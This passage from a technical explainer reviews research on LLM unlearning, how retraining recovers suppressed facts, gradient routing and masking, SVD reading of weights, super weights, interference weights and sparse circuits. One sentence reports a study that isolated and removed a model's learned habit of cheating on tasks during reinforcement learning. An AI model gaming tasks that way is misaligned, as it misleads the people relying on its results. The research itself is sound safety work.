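Each loss measures how badly the model predicts that text. The minus sign reverses ordinary training for the forget set, and α controls how strongly the method protects everything else. Another common method, RMU, disturbs the activations in a few layers when the prompt concerns the forget set. *K-Bench* (2026) also lists methods that intervene while the model runs and don't change the weights, so any knowledge stored there remains.

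Like an edit, unlearning can cancel a fact without erasing it. If the model's weights add 5 to the score of "Paris", a new contribution of −5 changes the answer as much as removing the original 5 would. Cancelling may also be easier to learn than erasing, because one component that responds to a whole topic can suppress thousands of facts.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal more strictly. They take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the fact if the mutual information is zero:

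I(U(θ); Y) = 0

In other words, the weights after unlearning contain no information about the answer. If the founding year had been 1949 instead of 1948, unlearning would have produced the same weights, apart from random differences from training.

### The retraining test

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with an experiment. They divided a set of facts into five groups of 157 and applied unlearning to all five. They then retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. The facts were nearly independent, such as the years of different twentieth-century events, so learning some should not help anyone guess the rest. If the model could again answer questions about the fifth group, it must have held those facts all along. In the example above, retraining would have worn away the −5 that covered the whole topic.

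They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly in Llama 3 8B. For facts from pretraining, accuracy on the fifth group returned to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. That result is for unlearning that lowered the model's accuracy on other questions by at most 5%, but harsher unlearning also left facts in the model. When RMU was strong enough to lower accuracy on the retain set to 25%, about the level of guessing, retraining still recovered most of the event years.

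Facts the researchers had added by fine-tuning were easier to remove. After two of the three methods, a model that had learned invented birthdays recovered less than 35% of its accuracy when retrained. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31% after the same retraining, so the two methods can have left little of the knowledge in place. Unlearning tests that use invented, fine-tuned facts may therefore overstate how well a method removes knowledge from pretraining.

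A high recovery rate shows the facts were still in the model. A low rate doesn't prove they were gone, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, and retraining on some facts then wouldn't recover the others.

Newer methods resist relearning better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) repeated Deeb and Roger's test on models that had forgotten equally well, and those trained with its method consistently regained less accuracy. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested a 7-billion-weight model on biosecurity questions. A standard unlearning method had reduced the model's accuracy to 26%, but brief retraining raised it to 51%. In a stronger test, accuracy reached 63% with the standard method and 36% with a hardened version. The retraining text came from the forget set, so part of each rise may be new learning rather than recovery.

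Most unlearning methods in use still hide more knowledge than they remove. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that these methods are about as easy to undo as the training that teaches models to refuse. One explanation in the survey is that a standard method leaves the weights in a narrow valley of the loss, where small changes can reverse the unlearning.

### Aiming at the weights that hold the fact

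If unlearning fails because it suppresses facts from the wrong part of the model, changing the right part should work better. *Mechanistic Unlearning* tested this by editing three models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, to give 16 or 64 athletes a different sport. The researchers then retrained each model on the true sports of half of these athletes and asked it about the other half. Up to 63% of the old knowledge returned when they had used causal tracing to choose which weights to change. Only about 20% returned when they had changed the feed-forward layers that look up the sport. They identified those layers by finding where a simple classifier's ability to read the sport from the activations rose fastest.

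The activations supported the same conclusion. After edits guided by causal tracing, the classifier could still identify the original sport from early-layer activations almost perfectly. But the retraining result comes from this one task. On the paper's other tasks, the choice of weights made no difference because the old answers were either too easy or too hard to recover.

*SoK* (2025), a survey, describes less favourable evidence from controlled experiments, in which unlearning worked equally well on randomly chosen regions of a model. Judging only by a model's answers, changes to almost any part of it can remove a fact, just as edits can work at many layers.

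None of these comparisons used a model in which the locations of the facts were known. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) made such models by choosing where to plant the facts. They split 1,200 invented people, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, into six groups, and assigned each group its own random 5%, drawn from nearly all the model's weights. They then continued training models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, letting text about a person change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change any weight.

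They then tried to make the models forget three of the groups. They scored how well each method targeted the right weights by calculating the probability that a weight assigned to those groups showed more sign of the unlearning than a weight outside them, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best ordinary method scored 0.515, even though the model's answers suggested strong forgetting. A simple method that was given the true locations of the weights scored 0.915. The model it produced also leaked the fewest addresses after fine-tuning on other personal data, whereas models treated with two methods that try to locate facts before removing them leaked many.

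Targeting the weights that store a fact can therefore make its removal last, although this was not always necessary. For phone and driver's license numbers, the best ordinary method resisted recovery as well as the method given the true locations. The models are also a hard test of finding the right weights, because ordinary training would probably not scatter a fact over a random 5% of the weights, and methods that look for particular layers or modules have little chance of finding such a pattern.

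Researchers still disagree on how to use evidence about where facts are stored. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that unlearning resists reversal when it concentrates on weights that matter for the forget set and spares those that matter for the retain set. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats a fact's location as one input when choosing which weights to edit, and lets that choice change during unlearning. One reason to let it change is that further training can shift which components matter, so a map made beforehand may go out of date (*Navigating by Old Maps*, 2026).

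### Choosing the location before training

The method that knew the true locations in *LACUNA* worked because researchers had chosen them in advance. A developer can do the same while first training a model. Ordinary training moves each weight w a small step against its gradient g, which measures how increasing the weight would affect the loss. Gradient routing multiplies that step by a mask m:

w ← w − η · m · g

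Here η is the step size. The weight learns from the current text as usual if m is 1 and not at all if m is 0. The developer chooses m based on the text and the weight, so that the model learns a subject mainly in weights reserved for it.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, tried this on a model with 28 million weights trained on children's stories:

1. They tagged every story that mentioned a tree, forest or woodland, about a fifth of the total.
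2. They added extra neurons to several layers.
3. They trained the model from scratch. Selected words in the tagged stories trained the extra neurons normally, while the original parts of those layers learned from them more slowly, or even in reverse.
4. They deleted the extra neurons and briefly trained the model on the other stories to repair the damage.

If developers simply filter out the unwanted text they have tagged, the model still learns freely from whatever they missed. Gradient routing can direct some of that learning to the reserved weights, through an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the reserved weights help to predict a subject, they also reduce the error on untagged text about it, which leaves less for the other weights to learn. In another model, they routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the residual stream, and that dimension also came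 to represent words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

Routing removed more than filtering did when the tags were incomplete, but filtering resisted retraining best when they were complete. Routing also made the model worse at the remaining stories, in proportion to how much text the researchers routed.

The side effects were clearer in a model with 700 million weights, where the researchers routed 20 words related to virology. Deleting the reserved neurons raised the loss by about 1.7 on virology text, but by 1.9 on ordinary educational text. After repair and a little retraining on virology, the increases were 0.18 on virology text and 0.03 on educational text. The loss on virology text was then higher by more, as intended, but the difference was small, and the model had evidently used the reserved neurons for much besides virology.

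### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a project from Anthropic's fellows program, changed both the masks and the treatment of ordinary text. Cloud and colleagues had blocked gradients at the activations. In a feed-forward layer that computes W₂a from its neuron values a, blocking the gradient at a protects the matrix before the neurons, but W₂ still learns from the tagged text because its gradient is δaᵀ, where δ is the gradient at the layer's output. The new method, selective gradient masking, calculates every gradient normally and then sets those of the protected weights to zero.

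It sorts the training text into three piles:

| Text | How the model processes it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged for removal | With all its weights | Only the reserved ones |
| Tagged as safe to keep | With the reserved weights set to zero | Only the others |
| Untagged | With all its weights | All |

The safe text teaches the model to work without the reserved weights. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero permanently.

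In one experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove the Spanish afterward. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish. To measure leaks, they left some Spanish text untagged and compared the finished model with ordinary models trained on known amounts of Spanish. When 144 million Spanish tokens, a fifth of the total, were untagged, the model did as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. That is a leak of 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7%. With filtering, the leak is 100% by definition, since the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leaks shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, but commercial models are far larger.

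The more realistic experiment removed biology from a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia. A weak filter on the training data drops only biology articles and misses the biology in articles about medicine. A strict filter also drops medicine, chemistry and the environment, along with much that is worth keeping. Masking removed more biology than either filter and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict one. It reduced the model's general ability by about as much as training with 5% to 6% less compute would.

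The researchers then trained each model on a mix of text that included biology until it predicted biology text as well as a model from which nothing had been removed.

| Method | Biology text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 85 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 92 million tokens |

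Masking therefore held up about seven times as long as conventional unlearning, and about as long as never showing the model the text. A little of that durability may come from the masked model being weaker in general. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model of the same general ability, whose training they had stopped early, the two recovered similarly in the later stages. All these results measure how well models predict text, not how well they perform dangerous tasks. Removing knowledge also doesn't stop a user from putting the missing information into the prompt.

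### Larger models and several removable subjects

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to models with up to 5 billion weights. Their method, GRAM, gives each sensitive subject its own small module beside every feed-forward layer. The combined output is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

E₁ is the main feed-forward layer, which is always on. Each m switches one module on (1) or off (0). In the main experiment, the modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on virology always trained the virology module, and trained the shared weights half the time. Training the shared weights on virology text more often improves the model's knowledge of virology but makes that knowledge harder to remove.

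Four switches give 16 possible versions of the model from one training run, while filtering needs a separate run for each version. Roland and colleagues scored each version on a subject by how far through training an ordinary model was when it predicted that subject equally well, with 1 meaning the end of training. With complete labels, GRAM came close to filtering at every size they tested. With half the labels missing, removed subjects scored 0.60 under GRAM and 0.85 under filtering. General English alone is enough to predict much of a virology paper, so a score of 0.60 does not mean that 60% of the specialist knowledge survives.

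Better labels are often unavailable. Shilov and colleagues point out that a classifier from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering for open-weight models, caught 98% of hazardous biology text, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Using it meant discarding over 8% of the training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead of whole documents. It also notes that filtering depends on an outside classifier, while gradient routing uses what the model itself has learned.

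Neither approach can cleanly separate knowledge that overlaps. Making a vaccine and making a pathogen draw on much of the same biology, so removing a module that held all of it would also remove what is needed for vaccines. Anthropic has not tested GRAM on the largest models or applied it to any Claude model. Roland and colleagues also do not know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

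### Models that already exist

These methods can do little for a model that has already been trained, because the masks have to be in place while it learns. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes applying routing to finished models with up to 32 billion weights. The researchers added new neurons, confined a newly learned habit of cheating on tasks to some of them, and then removed those neurons. But the original weights stayed frozen, so the model kept what it had learned in pretraining.

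*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes a method that can start from an existing model. The method suppresses the unwanted knowledge, then trains a new model from random weights to imitate the first model's outputs. The knowledge no longer appears in those outputs, and the new model does not inherit the weights in which it was hidden. In the experiments, however, the new model needed as many training steps as the original had taken in pretraining.

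## Reading weight matrices directly

Tracing and ablation test a model only on the prompts a researcher chooses. The weights are the same for every prompt, so someone who could read them as programmers read source code could find out what a trained model contains without choosing the right prompts. Several methods attempt this with few or no runs of the model.

### Turning a matrix into lists of words

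Geva and colleagues used the unembedding matrix to turn the value vectors of single neurons into lists of the words those vectors promote, with limited success. The same step can be applied to any vector in the weights that has as many dimensions as the residual stream.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) supplies other vectors to try. It rewrites any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices:

M = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

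Here v is a piece's input direction, u is its output direction, and the singular value s is its strength. The strongest piece comes first. The v's have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and the same is true of the u's.

Take the matrix with rows (2.4, 8.2) and (6.8, 2.4). Its decomposition has two pieces:

- s₁ = 10, v₁ = (0.6, 0.8), u₁ = (0.8, 0.6)
- s₂ = 5, v₂ = (0.8, −0.6), u₂ = (−0.6, 0.8)

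Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. Multiplying each token's unembedding row by u₁ and u₂ gives these scores:

| Token | Unembedding row | Score along u₁ | Score along u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (0.9, 0.5) | 1.02 | −0.14 |
| Rome | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| cat | (−0.5, 0.9) | 0.14 | 1.02 |
| dog | (−0.7, 0.7) | −0.14 | 0.98 |

A reader could not tell from the four numbers in the matrix that its stronger piece promotes capital cities and its weaker piece promotes pets. Comparing the v's with the token embeddings gives similar lists for the input side.

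*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) credits Millidge and Black (2022) with applying this idea to attention matrices, and credits them and Dar and colleagues with extending it to weight matrices in general. In GPT-2 medium, the directions of one late attention head produce lists of words about fire, ice, rain and animals. Deleting the fire direction from the weights makes the word "fire" less likely after a prompt that calls for it, while deleting the ice direction makes "fire" more likely. Deleting a single direction rarely changes the model's overall behaviour, though, because other heads and layers promote the same words.

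Newer versions also measure how much each piece affects the model's output. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* splits the feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 models into pairs of a detector (v) and an effector (u), and calculates each pair's contribution to a prediction. This is orders of magnitude faster than training a substitute for the layer, such as a transcoder. *Beyond Components* (2025) masks single directions inside attention heads and feed-forward layers to find the ones that affect the output.

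### What the decomposition can miss

SVD always returns directions at right angles, and a model need not store its facts that way. The two-fact memory from the section on feed-forward layers, with rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), is a simple case. It was built from one piece for France and Paris and another for Japan and Tokyo, but SVD splits it differently:

| Singular value | Responds to | Output |
|---|---|---|
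| 1.26 | What the two questions have in common | Paris and Tokyo in equal parts |
| 0.63 | The difference between the two questions | Paris minus Tokyo |

The sum of these pieces gives exactly the same answers to both questions as before, but neither piece is one of the two facts. If the two keys had been at right angles, the singular values would have been equal. Any pair of perpendicular directions would then have been valid, so the algorithm could have returned the two facts or any mixture of them. Large matrices often have many nearly equal singular values, and tiny changes to the weights can then mix the corresponding directions.

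A matrix that writes to a stream of width 4,096 also has at most 4,096 directions, while superposition could let it hold many more features.

Researchers usually look only at the directions with the largest singular values, which may be a mistake. *Small Singular Values Matter* compared the singular values of trained transformers' weight matrices with those of random matrices. The largest values differed from the random pattern, as expected, but so did the smallest. The directions associated with these differing values overlapped considerably with the main directions in the model's activations, which suggests that training had shaped the smallest ones too.

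### Searching for a topic

If weight vectors correspond to words, it should be possible to search the weights for a concept. Armengol-Estapé, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can We Statically Locate Knowledge in Large Language Models?* by looking for weights whose vectors resemble the concept's embedding. "Statically" means without running the model. They tried the search on several models, with a range of financial concepts and with toxic language, and report that it shows promise but has limitations.

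A search for "bond" can find weights that promote financial words, but those weights may not hold any fact about a particular bond. A fact links a subject to an answer, so the search would have to match the input side and the output side at the same time. Translating directions into words also loses information. In GPT-2 models, a query made from a direction's own top tokens has a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with that direction, where 1 would be a perfect match.

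Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, applied SVD to newer models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only to the unembedding matrix. Each direction in that matrix assigns a score to every token, so no further projection is needed and the analysis takes five lines of code. For each of the 30 strongest directions, Miyashita listed the top 20 tokens and measured how similar their unembedding rows were by averaging the cosine similarity between pairs of rows.

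| Model | Tokens × width | Most similar group of tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 201,088 × 2,880 | Punctuation and words such as "the" and "for" | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 256,000 × 2,304 | English words in pre-1800 spelling, with the long s | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 151,936 × 1,536 | Characters of the Korean script | Above 0.6 |

Other directions in gpt-oss-120b grouped terms from software engineering ("Dependencies", "Errors") and technical specifications ("REQUIRED", "VALID"). In Qwen, several directions had top tokens that Miyashita considered too offensive to print. They appeared in both the base model and the version trained to follow instructions.

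Miyashita infers from the old spellings that Gemma's training data contained many digitised historical documents. That is plausible, but the similarity score is weak evidence for it. Miyashita also notes that tokens a model hardly ever saw in training can end up with almost identical rows, which would also produce a high score. The lists are also limited because Miyashita examined only one end of each direction. Which end counts as the top is arbitrary, since reversing the signs of both u and v leaves the matrix unchanged.

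The method looks more useful for finding glitch tokens, which are in a model's vocabulary but so rare in its training data that they can cause erratic output. Miyashita added up each token's contributions to all the directions, weighted by their singular values, and flagged the tokens with unusually low totals. For gpt-oss-120b this gave 9,819 candidates, or 4.9% of the vocabulary. They included many unused entries, a cluster of Chinese lottery spam and a Chinese token already known to cause glitches. Nobody has yet checked how many of the candidates cause problems.

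The matrix in this analysis has 579 million weights (201,088 × 2,880), or about 0.5% of the weights in gpt-oss-120b. It shows which words the model can produce and how they are grouped. The feed-forward layers, which hold nearly all the other weights, could store the fact that Paris is the capital of France without leaving any sign of it in this matrix.

### Super weights

Another approach is to look for weights that matter a great deal. Apple's *The Super Weight* shows that setting just one of Llama-7B's about 7 billion weights to zero leaves the model unable to write meaningful text. The weight is in an early feed-forward layer, at row 3,968 and column 7,003 of the matrix that writes to the residual stream. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, some larger than this one, does little harm.

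Finding a super weight takes one run of the model, because the weight produces an enormous activation. The position of the spike in the layer's output gives the weight's row, and the position of the spike in the layer's input gives its column. The activation stays in the residual stream through the later layers, whatever the prompt, and makes very common words such as "the" less likely. Without the super weight, those words become more likely and meaningful ones less likely.

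*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the effect in five models at the positions Apple had published. Zeroing two weights in OLMo-1B raised its perplexity from 13 to 47,951. Zeroing one weight in Mistral-7B reduced its accuracy on four-option science questions from 80% to 26%, about the level of guessing.

They then zeroed the two largest feed-forward weights in each of five other models, and almost nothing changed. They concluded that the effect is not universal. But they chose those weights by size, whereas Apple finds super weights from spikes in the activations, so the five models may have super weights elsewhere. The experiment does show that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance.

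A weight's importance is also a poor guide to what it stores. Without the super weight, Llama-7B can't produce the fact that Paris is the capital of France, or any other meaningful text. But a 16-bit weight can hold at most 16 bits, so it can't contain all the knowledge lost when it is removed. It keeps the model's activations in a range where the other weights work. Ablation alone would wrongly suggest that this weight stores every fact in the model.

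Subramanian and colleagues also found that training only the super weights is a bad way to teach a model something new. When they trained only the top-ranked positions in OLMo-1B, between 100 and 8,192 of them, accuracy on the science questions fell from 61% to about 25%. Training 4,096 random positions in the same kind of matrix raised it to 64%, although they ran that comparison only once.

Models divided into experts may have something similar. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are crucial in open models of this kind.

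### Connections that nobody needs

Even if researchers knew exactly which features a model uses, they would still have trouble reading the connections between them, because all the connections pass through the same residual stream. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of Anthropic measured the severity of this problem in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published in Transformer Circuits Thread.

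They trained a transformer with one layer, a width of 256 and 2.9 million weights on English text and computer code. They replaced its feed-forward layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features, keeping the transcoder's errors as a separate correction so that the model's predictions stayed the same. They then calculated the virtual weights. A virtual weight is the strength of the direct effect of one interpretable unit on another, and it comes from multiplying the matrices between them. For the effect of the input token "IN" on the output token "utions", for example:

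Virtual weight = (unembedding row of "utions") · (embedding of "IN")

The units are 4,096 tokens, 1,024 positions in the text, 4,096 features and 4,096 output scores. With four attention heads, the numbers of virtual weights are as follows.

| Connection | Calculation | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Token or position to output score | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Token or position to feature | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
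| Feature to output score | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Token or position to output score, through attention | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Token or position to feature, through attention | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Pairs that determine where attention goes | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |
| Total | | 331.4 million |

The 331 million virtual weights all come from 2.9 million real ones, so training cannot set them independently. The embeddings of 4,096 tokens have to share 256 dimensions, and some will overlap with the unembedding rows of unrelated words. Connections that exist only because of this crowding are called interference weights, and they are useless or harmful to the model's predictions.

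When the model reads the capitalised word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, it has to predict "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Someone who read the weights without running the model would conclude that it had learned to write "INutions".

The model does predict "E", because its other paths outweigh the mistake. Of the three main paths, the direct path from the current token and its position gives its highest score to "Mrs", attention to "ely", and the feed-forward layer to "ATION". But all three give "E" a fairly high score, so "E" has the highest total.

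### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner, Wu and Batson used two measures to identify interference weights. Effectiveness is how much a virtual weight changes the model's output probabilities. For a weight w that leads to output token j, the formula is

Effectiveness = ½ · w² · average of s² · pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

where s is how active the source is and pⱼ is the probability the model gives to token j. With invented numbers, suppose that "IN" is present (s = 1), its weight to "E" is 2, and "E" has a probability of 0.5. The effectiveness is ½ · 4 · 0.25 = 0.5. If the weight to "utions" is 4 but "utions" has a probability of 0.0001, its effectiveness is only about 0.0008. It is twice as large and some 600 times less effective, because raising the score of a word that has no chance barely changes the probabilities.

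Helpfulness is how much the model's average loss rises when a researcher removes the weight. For the same kind of weight, the change in loss at one position is

Change = log(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw, with the last term only if j is the correct next token

For a positive weight, the logarithm is negative and sw is positive, so the weight helps when j is right and does harm when j is wrong. Since "utions" is never right after "IN", the last term never applies, and the weight from "IN" to "utions" can only do harm.

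In the real model, that weight was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped far down the list and "E" rose to second place, behind "T".

A weight's size is sometimes a good guide to its importance. The largest weights from a feature for Chinese text pointed to Chinese punctuation and characters, and they helped the model. But for a feature that responds to word endings in French and other European languages, the largest weights pointed to Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moved those down, but some harmful weights remained among the helpful ones. Across the whole model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while weights of middling effectiveness were a mix of helpful and harmful.

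### How much remains after pruning

If most virtual weights were interference, removing them might leave a model small enough to read. Turner, Wu and Batson removed them starting with the least effective. Removing 70% raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, so the model gave the correct next token about 1% less probability on average. Removing 85% raised the loss by less than 0.1 nats, or up to about 10% less probability.

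These losses are small, but 15% of 331 million is 50 million weights, about 17 times as many as the original model had. When the researchers kept only about 1% of the weights, roughly the original count, performance fell badly.

A better measure than effectiveness would not help much. The researchers estimated helpfulness for a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, and average helpfulness was positive for 47.6% of them. Even counting only those with a statistically clear benefit, the share was in the tens of percent, so the model has more helpful virtual weights than parameters.

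About 2.4% of the virtual weights account for 90% of the total benefit in the sample. That share would be 8 million weights, nearly three times the size of the original model, and 99% of the benefit would take 45 million. These estimates leave out any interactions that appear when many weights are removed together.

The researchers suspect that the problem is the choice of units. A model might, for instance, use one rule for all tokens that end a word. That rule would become thousands of separate weights if written out token by token, and each weight would be helpful. Better units might therefore describe the same model with far fewer connections, but nobody has found them.

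The study also weakens the case for reading weights without running the model. The researchers ran this tiny model on 537 million tokens to calculate effectiveness and on a billion to measure helpfulness for a sample. They say the two measures do not scale well to the largest models. gpt-oss-120b would have about 40 billion direct connections from input tokens to output tokens (201,088 × 201,088), not counting any connections that involve features.

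### Training a model to have few connections

One way to avoid interference is to build a model with hardly any connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small models of this kind on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, training sparse models this way is a straightforward way to ensure that no interference weights remain.

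Gao and colleagues tested whether sparse models were easier to understand by giving them 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do it when every other part was fixed at its average value. These sets, called circuits, had about a sixteenth as many connections in sparse models as in ordinary dense models that predicted text equally well.

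The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type, so the model closes the string with a matching mark. The main parts of this circuit have only 41 connections to the whole network, so a person might be able to trace it without knowing the task in advance.

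Understanding a circuit can also show where a model will fail. One sparse model decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did make mistakes on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability.

If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model's predictions worse. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. The researchers do not expect the method to produce a state-of-the-art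 model.

They also tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two to match layer by layer, with maps that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for "double quotation mark" to "single" and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. A second test of when a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) instead factors the matrices of an existing dense model into sparse parts.

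A small circuit may not be the one the model uses. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) reproduced OpenAI's main results but found evidence that the circuits do not match the models' true computations. The search rewards a circuit for being small and getting the answer right, and a circuit can do both using a method the full model does not use. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the parts outside the circuit at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

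### Describing single weights

Most studies of circuits begin with a task, so they never examine weights that play no part in it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, sampled single feed-forward weights instead and asked whether a short description could say when each one matters:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most.
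2. Show those places to a language model, which writes up to 100 candidate rules as short computer programs. One such rule is "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".
3. Put the weight back only where the rule holds, then only where it does not hold, and measure the loss each time.

If the rule is good, restoring the weight where the rule holds should undo nearly all the damage, and restoring it elsewhere should undo almost none. For a rule f, the share of the damage undone is

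Recovery(f) = 1 − (loss with the weight restored where f holds − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

The rule's score is the smaller of Recovery(f) and 1 − Recovery(not f). Suppose the loss is normally 2.000 and rises to 2.010 without the weight. If restoring the weight only where the rule holds lowers the loss to 2.001, Recovery(f) is 0.9. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't hold lowers the loss to 2.009, Recovery(not f) is 0.1. Both quantities are then 0.9, so the score is 0.9. A weight passes if its rule scores at least 0.75 and holds at no more than half of all positions. Without the second condition, a rule that held nearly everywhere would pass without explaining anything.

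The stricter version of the test repeats the scoring on ten new samples of text and requires a reliably high average.

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
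| Pythia, dense, 70 million weights, trained on general text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

All the percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero. The gap between the columns is a reason for caution about automated descriptions, since almost everything that looked interpretable in the dense models no longer did on new text. The pass rates also vary by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the rules, although the order of the four models stays the same.

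Some of the successful descriptions are more precise than a description of a whole neuron. For example, one neuron in OpenAI's sparse model responds to numbers, but some of its nine incoming weights matter for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit numbers.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation if the zeros count as explained. This is true but uninformative, because about 98% to 99% of the parameters are zero. Their rules identify when a weight matters but not what it computes. Nearly all the rules concern one token or its immediate neighbours, so a weight that helps recall a fact about a person or a country would probably fail the test even if it had a clear role. The pass rates are therefore a lower bound on the share of weights with a clear role, but that bound is close to zero for Pythia, the only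 one of the four models trained on general text.

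## Splitting weights into parts that do separate jobs

Parameter decomposition splits weight matrices into simple pieces, as SVD does, but it evaluates the pieces by their effect on the model's final output. The pieces don't have to be at right angles to each other, and a matrix can have more of them than it has rows or columns, so in principle they can separate facts that a model packs together in superposition. Researchers hope each piece will do one job, such as detecting an open bracket or linking France to Paris.

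### What counts as a part

Researchers who use the method look for parts with four properties:

1. The parts add up to the original weights.
2. The model needs only a few of them for any one input.
3. Removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output unchanged.
4. Each part is as simple as possible.

Each part has to be simple, because otherwise the whole model would count as one part and researchers would learn nothing from the split. The model also has to need only some of the parts at once, or a researcher could just list its individual weights as the parts.

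The words "in any combination" matter because the effects of two parts can cancel out. Suppose the score of "Paris" is 10, and two of the parts contribute +3 and −3 to it. Removing both leaves the score at 10, but removing only one changes it to 7 or 13. A researcher who always removed them together would conclude that the model needs neither, although both count as needed under the stricter rule.

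Braun, Clive-Griffin, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) describe a worse case in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. For every training text, one could invent a separate part that produces the right output on its own, and label it as the only part the model needs for that text. This would work perfectly as long as all the other parts were off, but the result would be a table of answers that someone could write without looking inside the model.

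The rule catches such tables because their other parts change the output if they stay on. For example, two parts, one for each number, are enough to describe a layer that returns any pair of numbers unchanged. A table could instead have one part per input direction, so that the part for (0.6, 0.8) reproduces that input by itself. It then seems to need only one part for this input, while the two-part description needs both of its parts. But if the part for (1, 0) stays on, it adds (0.6, 0), and the output becomes (1.2, 0.8).

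Goodfire argues that parts with properties like these would be real computational structure. The argument applies to an actual model only to the extent that the model's parts have these properties.

### From APD to SPD

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), from early 2025, was the first method of this kind. Each of its parts had as many weights as the whole model, so splitting a model with 28 million weights into 10,000 parts would take 280 billion numbers.

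APD also required researchers to decide in advance how many parts an input should use. It estimated each part's influence from gradients, kept the most influential parts, and trained those to reproduce the model's output. Gradients can be misleading here for the same reason as with knowledge neurons. Apollo Research, which developed the method, acknowledged that the results took a lot of tuning and still mixed some mechanisms together. It suspected that setting the number of parts in advance was the cause.

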